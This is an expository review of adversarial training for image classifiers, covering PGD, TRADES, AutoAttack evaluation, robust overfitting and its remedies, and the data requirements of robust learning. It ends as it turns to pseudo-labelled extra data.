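# Synthetic training images in adversarial training: robust overfitting and clean accuracy

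## What has to be measured: robust overfitting and clean accuracy

Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to make the classifier err. It is used mainly in image recognition, where a neural network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Researchers have proposed many other defences since the mid-2010s, but stronger attacks have broken a large share of them. Adversarial training has held up, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still rank it among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

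Adversarial training has two known drawbacks. If training goes on too long, the network becomes less robust on images it has not seen, even as it becomes more robust on the images it trains on. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The network also makes more mistakes on unaltered images than it would after ordinary training.

Since 2021 the leading remedy has been to add synthetic images to the training set. These images come from a generative model, which is fitted to a collection of images so that it can produce new ones that resemble them. Most generators in this literature are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Training on synthetic images is attractive because robust classification appears to need far more examples than ordinary classification, and a generator can supply millions where the original dataset holds only tens of thousands.

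### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that hardly differs from a natural one but is misclassified by the network. To study such inputs, researchers must limit how much an attacker may change an image. They write the image as a list of pixel values $x$, the attacker's change as $\delta$, and the largest permitted change as $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

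The usual measure of the size of $\delta$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The main alternative is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. The usual $\ell_2$ limit for small images is 128/255, or about 0.5. This is a much weaker threat, because changing all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74.

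Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. The attacker in this literature normally knows everything about the network, including its weights.

### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

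$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $y$ the correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change to an image that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. In practice nobody has access to $\mathcal{D}$, so the average is over the training set, which has 50,000 images in the most popular dataset. This substitution makes robust overfitting possible, because a network can become much better at resisting attacks on the training images without improving on other images.

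No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss. Each step uses only the sign of that gradient and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 can range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108.

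*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used these settings for $\ell_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10, with ten such steps for every image. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training can easily take ten times as long as ordinary training.

A local search of this kind could miss much worse perturbations nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that PGD is an adequate attack to train against, but weaker evidence that it is adequate for evaluating a finished network, whose gradient may be useless for finding perturbations.

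### TRADES and the weight on stability

In the min-max objective the network learns only from attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the task into two parts and called the result TRADES. In the form that later work uses, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\cdot\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

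The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on the unaltered image and on the attacked one, which measures how far the attack moves the prediction and does not use the correct label. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as $1/\lambda$, sets how much stability counts relative to correctness.

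Raising $\beta$ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. With $\beta = 1$ it reached 87.01 per cent clean and 44.68 per cent robust accuracy; with $\beta = 5$ the figures were 81.72 and 50.64 per cent. A rise in clean accuracy therefore means little by itself, because lowering $\beta$ can produce one.

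Zhang and colleagues gave a toy example in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly gets all of them wrong under attack. One that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is more robust. But the attacker in this example can move any point into a stripe of the opposite class, while the budgets for photographs are meant to be too small to turn an image of one class into an image of another. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the loss on real images comes from such a conflict and how much from having too little data.

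### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from small images, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. The sizes below come from Wang and colleagues, except in the ImageNet row.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) or 128/255 ($\ell_2$) |
| CIFAR-100 | the same numbers and size of image, 100 classes | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) |
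| SVHN | 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of cropped digits, 10 classes | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 training and 10,000 test images, 64×64 pixels, 200 of ImageNet's classes | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly at 224×224 pixels | 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) |

The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for the other datasets, so robust accuracies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet measure resistance to attacks of different strengths.

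### Why AutoAttack and RobustBench are the accepted test

Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network is an upper bound on the true figure, because other attacks might succeed where the ones tried failed. A weak attack therefore overestimates robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two features of PGD.

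One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, which the user has to choose and which strongly affects how well the attack works. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all of its output scores by a constant. This doesn't change the network's decisions, but PGD, which had been ineffective, then gave a much more accurate estimate of how weak the defence was.

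Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived the previous ones:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works by trying out changes and observing the network's output.

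An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They presented the set as a minimum test for any new defence and stated explicitly that it was not meant to be the strongest possible attack.

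*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with a fixed budget for each dataset. The organisers run the evaluation themselves instead of using reported figures, and they also list any lower robust accuracy achieved by another attack. They exclude three kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable: networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimisation procedure for each input. A classifier trained on synthetic images meets these rules because the generator is not used after training.

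The organisers also flag any entry whose robustness AutoAttack may overestimate. They introduced the flag after a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack, and then 7.40 per cent when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. In the AutoAttack run, Square Attack had already lowered the score by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, a sign that the gradients were misleading. The organisers now flag an entry whenever this drop exceeds 0.2 points.

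RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but none for SVHN or TinyImageNet, where the published figures come from each paper's own AutoAttack runs. Many papers also report accuracy against PGD with 40 steps (PGD-40), because it takes little enough compute to run throughout training. Robust accuracy tends to be higher against PGD-40 than against AutoAttack. One of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models scored 64.61 per cent against PGD-40 and 63.35 against AutoAttack, a difference larger than some of the improvements claimed in this field. Subtracting a figure measured with one attack from a figure measured with the other is therefore not a valid way to compare models.

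### Four quantities that papers call a gap

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They found that, after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises the loss on attacked test images. In ordinary deep learning, training for as long as possible usually does no such harm. The best-to-last drop measures the effect directly. It is the robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) minus the accuracy at the final checkpoint. In their standard CIFAR-10 run, the drop was 8.2 points.

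How researchers choose the best checkpoint slightly affects the overfitting they measure. Rice and colleagues chose the one with the lowest robust error on the test set. Because this picks the best of many noisy measurements, the drop from that checkpoint to the last one tends to be slightly above zero even without overfitting. Wang and colleagues chose theirs using 1,024 images held back from the training set, so the last checkpoint sometimes does better on the test set than the chosen one. They also report the difference as last minus best, so overfitting appears in their tables as a negative number.

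The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images at the same checkpoint. Without added images, Wang and colleagues found a gap of nearly 60 points at the end of training. A smaller gap is not always better, because the gap can shrink when training accuracy falls as well as when test accuracy rises. For example, a network that gave every image the same label would have almost no gap.

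A third quantity is the gap in robust accuracy between two different networks, one trained with external data and one without. External data here means real images from outside the benchmark's own training set. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) focuses on this gap. On CIFAR-10, the best known model at the time reached 65.87 per cent robust accuracy with external images and 57.14 per cent without them, a shortfall of 8.73 points. The external images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. That gave Gowal and colleagues a practical reason to look for a substitute, and they used generators trained only on the original training set.

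The loss of clean accuracy is an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on unaltered images minus that of an adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Papers on robustness seldom report an ordinary model's accuracy, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, computed this difference, with the sign reversed, for nearly all of the 186 models on RobustBench. The mean loss was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

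An invented example shows how far these quantities can come apart. Suppose someone trains a network on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images added and records the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Epoch (invented data) | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Clean, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 66 | 55 | 84 |
| 200 | 76 | 58 | 86 |
| 300 | 81 | 59 | 87 |
| 400 | 85 | 60 | 87 |

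Robust test accuracy never falls, so the final checkpoint is also the best one, the best-to-last drop is zero, and by the definition above there is no robust overfitting. Yet the robust generalisation gap grows from 5 points to 25 by epoch 400. If a network of the same kind trained with external data reaches 66 per cent robust accuracy, this one is 6 points short. If an ordinarily trained network reaches 96 per cent clean accuracy, this one is 9 points below it. A paper could truthfully report that synthetic images had "closed the gap" in this run, meaning the best-to-last drop, but that would badly mislead a reader who took "the gap" to mean any of the other three quantities.

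### Two tests

Any claim that synthetic images help should be tested in two ways. The first is to check whether the final checkpoint is as robust as the best one. This requires robust test accuracy at both checkpoints, measured under the same attack, from a run long enough for overfitting to have appeared. Results from the best checkpoint alone can't show this, because stopping early avoids the loss of robustness without removing its cause.

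The other test is clean accuracy, which requires two comparisons. Comparing the network with an adversarially trained baseline of the same architecture, budget and $\beta$ isolates what the added images contributed. The baseline should be at its best checkpoint, because overfitting also lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and an overfitted baseline would exaggerate the images' benefit. If the baseline in the invented example had 83 per cent clean accuracy, the images added 4 points. Comparing the network with an ordinary model then shows how much clean accuracy is still lost, which in the example is 9 of the original 13 points.

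The measured drop in clean accuracy depends a good deal on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Against the best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind, which scores 99.50 per cent, Bunzel's mean drop rises from 7.59 points to 12.01, but part of that difference comes from the stronger architectures of the best classifiers rather than from adversarial training. A fairer baseline for much of this literature is WRN-28-10, a widely used WideResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. Wang and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way, and it scored 96.15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 80.47 on CIFAR-100.

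Matching architectures is harder for the largest networks. Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained WRN-70-16, the architecture that holds many of the records, and used a related network's 95.34 per cent instead. That is lower than the score of the much smaller WRN-28-10, so the record-holders on CIFAR-10 probably lose somewhat more clean accuracy than the table shows. The smallest loss for any CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is 0.11 points when such substitutes are included, but 2.18 points among the 41 models for which Bunzel had a score for the exact architecture.

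## Measuring robust overfitting before adding images

Synthetic images are one of several ways to reduce robust overfitting, and most of the others take far less compute. To judge what the images add, we need to know how robust a network can become without them if we stop training at the right moment or make small changes to the procedure.

### What happens after the learning rate drops

Rice and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a pre-activation ResNet-18, but used WRN-28-10 for the main CIFAR-10 run and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Such schedules are common in deep learning because large steps make quick progress early and small steps allow fine adjustment later.

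On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell for the rest of the run, ending at 48.6 per cent. The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table converts the reported error rates into accuracies, in per cent. The attack is PGD throughout, and the final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Drop | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
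|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

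The ImageNet row is the least reliable. Rice and colleagues kept training a network that others had released, and its robust accuracy over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean accuracy fell in that run and in the $\ell_2$ run on CIFAR-100. In the other runs it rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so tracking clean accuracy alone would have missed the robust overfitting.

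Rice and colleagues tried linear, cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules, as well as one with many small cuts over 500 epochs. All led to overfitting, and all peaked at a lower robust accuracy than the schedule with abrupt cuts. Larger networks overfitted too. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8 to 58.2 per cent and the final one from 48.6 to 51.2 per cent, but the wider network still lost 7 points between its best and final accuracy.

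These results also changed the ranking of training methods. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6 per cent, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early as well, with the same architecture and attack, it reached 57.7 per cent. The apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came mostly from early stopping rather than from a better loss function.

### Remedies that did no better than stopping early

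Early stopping requires a way to choose the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the ResNet-18 checkpoint that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Early stopping therefore recovers all but about 0.2 points of the drop from the best checkpoint to the last.

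They then tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting and trained each network to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, finished at 51.2 per cent. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, finished at 50.9, and an $\ell_1$ penalty on large weights at 47.0. For an $\ell_2$ penalty the paper gives two final figures, 44.8 and 48.6, both well below the result with early stopping. Combining these methods with early stopping gained almost nothing over early stopping alone, since the best checkpoints with cutout, mixup and the $\ell_2$ penalty scored between 53.3 and 53.7 per cent. Penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting also blocked much of the learning, so training and test accuracy were similar but low.

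The one exception was more data. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 external images from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and drew half of each training batch from them. The best checkpoint reached 59.8 per cent robust accuracy, far above anything else they tried. The final average was only 52.9 per cent, but most of this drop was noise, since robust accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch over a range of almost ten points and showed no steady decline. Without the whole learning curve, the drop would look like severe overfitting.

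### Why robust accuracy falls

The success of the external images suggests that the basic problem is a shortage of data, and theory gives this some support. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which ones to attend to. In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. They proved that the network can fit its training set almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new images if the budget is small compared with the signal and $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough, where $N$ is the number of training images and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A weaker signal therefore requires more images, and the requirement becomes stricter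 for larger budgets.

A shortage of data can't explain the timing, however, because the training set is the same size before and after the learning rate is cut. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the cut itself, treating the min-max objective as a game between an attacker and a learner. Robust test accuracy stayed level until the end of training when they kept the learning rate constant, but it began to fall immediately whenever they cut the rate, and deeper cuts produced larger declines.

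Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the smaller steps after a learning rate cut let the network memorise the attacks on its training images. Suppose an attack adds faint patterns typical of dogs to a photograph of a cat. While the learning rate is high, the network can't fit such details, and the attack keeps working. They collected attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a learning rate cut, the later checkpoints still labelled fewer than 25 per cent correctly, but after a cut they got most of them right. To do this, the network has in effect learned that these dog patterns mean "cat". That is false for other images, and it lets an attacker easily get a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" by adding more dog patterns to it.

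This account predicts that a network that often mistook cats for dogs in training before the cut should more often mistake dogs for cats in testing afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues found this correlation between pairs of classes after the cut and almost none without it. The account also explains why ordinary training hardly suffers, since it has no attacks to memorise. When the researchers varied the attack budget used in training, overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and milder on either side. This fits the account, because weak attacks leave little to memorise and very strong ones are too hard to memorise even with small steps.

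The learning rate cut is probably not essential to robust overfitting, though. In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, which started from a learning rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any cut. This suggests that a low learning rate leads to overfitting, whether the run starts there or is cut to it. Keeping the rate high wouldn't solve the problem, because the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes just after the first cut.

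#### Hard examples and wrong labels

Some training images may do much more damage than others. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six training methods, and compared them at their most robust checkpoints. With ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. With the much larger WRN-34-10, the number was 1,559. They call these images robustly unlearnable for the given architecture.

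Lee and Chung explain the harm with a two-layer network that can detect one kind of class signal but not another. It first learns the signal it can detect, after which most images have a low loss and hardly affect the weights. Images with the other signal still have a high loss. The network can reduce it only by memorising the random noise in each of these images, and an attacker can then exploit its sensitivity to that noise. They proved that in this model the robust test error goes to zero without such images, but a handful of them brings it close to one half, no better than guessing between the two classes.

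They also tested the idea on real images by replacing up to 20 per cent of the learnable images in a subset of CIFAR-10 with unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the more a ResNet-18 overfitted. This is better evidence than the theory, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and measures the effect.

A further test used adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the predictions of a robust teacher instead of the plain labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, the best-to-last drop was 7.23 points with a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images and 0.53 points with an uncertain one. The confident teacher was a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained on synthetic images, so a network that has benefited from such images can still cause overfitting in a smaller student. The two teachers also differ in other ways, but Lee and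 Chung found the same relationship between teacher confidence and student overfitting across a wider set of public models.

The number of hard images can't fully explain robust overfitting. WRN-34-10 has less than a third as many as ResNet-18, yet in the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues its robust accuracy fell slightly more by the end of training. A larger network needs to memorise fewer images, but it is also better at memorising them.

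Wrong labels would do similar damage, since a network can fit a wrongly labelled image only by memorising it. Lee and Chung argue that their hard images are not simply corrupted, because larger networks can learn many of them. But larger networks can also memorise more wrong labels, so this doesn't rule out corruption. Wang, Li and colleagues argue against label noise as the main cause because ordinary training can also memorise random labels but seldom overfits in this way.

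Label noise does have a provable connection with the robust generalisation gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derived a lower bound on that gap for the squared loss:

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\Big)^2$$

Here the gap is a difference in loss rather than accuracy, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $\hat R$ is the loss on unaltered training images, $\rho$ is the budget, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. No network can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$ on new images. If a network's loss on its training images is lower than that, and its output changes slowly enough that attacks make little difference, there must be a gap. For example, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. If the labels contain no noise, the bound gives no information.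 The bound also applies to any single checkpoint, so it can't explain why robust accuracy falls during training.

These explanations are largely compatible. A low learning rate makes memorisation possible, hard or wrongly labelled images encourage it, and a small dataset increases the effect of the memorised details. The 2026 theories (Zhang, Ding and colleagues; Lee and Chung) are weak evidence for the size of any of these effects on real images, because both assume that the number of input dimensions is at least roughly the square of the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each image would need roughly 2.5 billion dimensions, but it has 3,072.

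### Cheaper remedies that improve on early stopping

Since 2020 researchers have found several methods that remove most of the drop in robust accuracy and raise its peak. Wang, Li and colleagues ran the main ones under the same conditions for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, choosing the best checkpoint on a validation set. The robust accuracies below are percentages against AutoAttack at 8/255, and ResNet-18 means the pre-activation version.

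| Method | ResNet-18, clean, best checkpoint | ResNet-18, robust, best | ResNet-18, robust, final | WRN-34-10, robust, best | WRN-34-10, robust, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 81.61 | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11 | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
| Learned smoothing | 84.06 | 49.82 | 49.37 | 53.59 | 53.55 |
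| Weight averaging with CutMix | 80.24 | 49.67 | 49.59 | 55.11 | 53.60 |
| ReBAT | 81.86 | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |
| ReBAT with CutMix | 79.02 | 50.18 | 50.22 | 55.75 | 55.72 |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights being trained. After each update, the average $\varphi$ becomes $\gamma\varphi + (1-\gamma)\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the current weights and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This adds almost no overhead and raises the peak by 2.4 points on ResNet-18. It doesn't prevent overfitting, because the average of many overfitted networks is also overfitted.

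Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, perturbs both the images and the weights. Before each update, it moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, then computes the update from there. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and such solutions are harder to reach by memorising individual images. The method almost eliminates the drop on both networks, although clean accuracy on ResNet-18 is slightly lower than with plain training.

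Learned smoothing (Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines weight averaging with distillation. The network learns partly from the softer predictions of previously trained networks, which makes it less likely to become fully confident about every training label. Of the methods in the table, learned smoothing has the highest clean accuracy on ResNet-18, and its drop is below half a point.

Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) combined weight averaging with data augmentation, which alters the training images. They preferred CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Rice and colleagues had found that augmentation alone gained nothing over early stopping, so the benefit comes from using both. Combining them probably helps because augmentation delays overfitting, so the average can draw on many good networks instead of a few.

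How well CutMix works depends on the size of the network. On WRN-34-10, it raises the peak robust accuracy with weight averaging by about 2.5 points, although robust accuracy still falls by 1.5 points by the end of training. On ResNet-18, it removes the drop but doesn't raise the peak, probably because the smaller network can't fit the more varied images in 200 epochs. Extending training to 500 epochs raised its final robust accuracy only from 49.59 to 49.70 per cent.

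Wang, Li and colleagues' own method, ReBAT, uses a milder cut in the learning rate and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of its running average. With CutMix, the final robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 50.22 per cent after 200 epochs to 51.32 after 500, so longer training helped again. Without CutMix, a variant with stronger attacks after the learning-rate cut raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.4 points, but clean accuracy fell from 81.86 to 78.71 per cent.

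A more recent proposal reuses old attacks. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, argue that a network adapts to the latest attacks and forgets earlier ones. They store the attacked version of each training image from the previous epoch and add a penalty for the difference between the network's predictions on the stored version and on the unaltered image. The penalty is larger when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the stored version. They added this to TRADES on a ResNet-18, with these results against AutoAttack:

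| Dataset | TRADES, clean | With MemLoss, clean | TRADES, robust | With MemLoss, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.85 | 83.08 | 48.84 | 49.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.26 | 56.81 | 21.98 | 24.24 |
| SVHN | 90.49 | 90.10 | 49.65 | 51.58 |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 is substantial, and clean accuracy also rises. But all these scores come from early-stopped checkpoints, which Mahdi and colleagues selected on the test set. The scores show that MemLoss raises peak accuracy, but not whether it reduces the drop with further training.

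### The baseline for synthetic images

The fair comparison for robust accuracy is with an early-stopped network. Suppose synthetic images brought a WRN-34-10 to 56 per cent against AutoAttack. That would be about 10 points above the final checkpoint of plain PGD training in the table above, but early stopping alone would give 6 of those points. It would be about 0.3 points above ReBAT and CutMix, which use no extra images.

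Clean accuracy needs more care because early stopping can reduce it. The plain ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 81.61 per cent at its most robust checkpoint and 84.67 per cent at the end of training. If synthetic images let a network train to the end without losing robustness, it may gain some of those 3 points from the longer training alone. On ImageNet, however, overfitting greatly reduced clean accuracy. A paper that reports both checkpoints of its baseline lets readers see how much of a gain in clean accuracy comes from longer training.

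Robust accuracy remains low even with the best of these remedies. The highest figure in the CIFAR-10 comparison is 55.75 per cent, so the network still misclassifies more than four in ten images under attack. With a ResNet-18, the highest robust accuracies that Wang, Li and colleagues measured were 27.60 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 20.67 per cent on TinyImageNet.

The robust generalisation gap also stays wide. In Lee and Chung's distillation experiments, the uncertain teacher reduced the average best-to-last drop to about half a point, but the students were still 28.13 points more robust on their training images than on test images. With the confident teacher, the gap was 53.20 points. Early stopping narrows the gap less usefully, because it ends training before the network becomes very robust on its training images.

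## Why extra samples can help, and when they cannot

Extra images were the only thing Rice and colleagues tried that raised robust accuracy well above what early stopping achieves. Those images were real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 learns from the same images as the classifier, so it isn't obvious that its output should help.

### Why robust classification needs more examples

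Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model simple enough to solve on paper. Each example has $d$ features and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The features are

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed pattern that separates the two classes, $z$ is independent Gaussian noise in every feature, and $\sigma$ is the size of that noise. The learner has to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ labelled examples. A natural way is to multiply each example by its label and take the average, $\hat\mu$. The classifier then labels a new example by the sign of the score $\hat\mu^\top x$.

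Suppose every entry of $\mu$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. Each entry of $\hat\mu$ is then the true value plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. These errors do little harm in ordinary classification because they have random signs and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of features.

Errors in $\hat\mu$ do much more harm under attack. An attacker who may change each feature by $\epsilon$ moves every feature against the sign of $\hat\mu$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\sum_j|\hat\mu_j|$. The errors can't cancel in this sum because it uses absolute values. When the errors are large, the sum is about $0.8\,d\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the true pattern contributes only about $d$ to the score. The attack therefore succeeds unless $n$ is greater than roughly $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$.

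The table shows this calculation for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.4\sqrt{d}$. The noise grows with the number of features so that the ordinary task stays about equally hard.

| Features ($d$) | Noise ($\sigma$) | Examples for 1% error, no attack | Examples for 1% error, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 1 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 63 | 1 | about 830 |

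In this model, one example is enough for ordinary classification in any dimension, but robust classification needs more examples as the dimension grows. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number needed grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ for every training algorithm, not just averaging, and for every kind of classifier, including deep networks.

The model describes photographs less well than it describes networks, because neighbouring pixels vary together and the photographs of one class are not a single pattern plus noise. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many images CIFAR-10 would need. However, Schmidt and colleagues found a similar difference between ordinary and robust training in experiments on standard image datasets.

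### Extra photographs without human labels

Most of the additional examples don't need human labels. In the case with a million features, a classifier built from one labelled example labels more than 99 per cent of new examples correctly. Averaging slightly more than 100 further examples labelled by this classifier produces a new classifier as robust as one built from 100 correctly labelled examples. Labels produced by a classifier are called pseudo-labels.

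In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result and tried the method on CIFAR-10. They selected 500,000 photographs resembling CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier trained on the 50,000 original images. They then trained a WRN-28-10 on both sets with a loss similar to that of TRADES.

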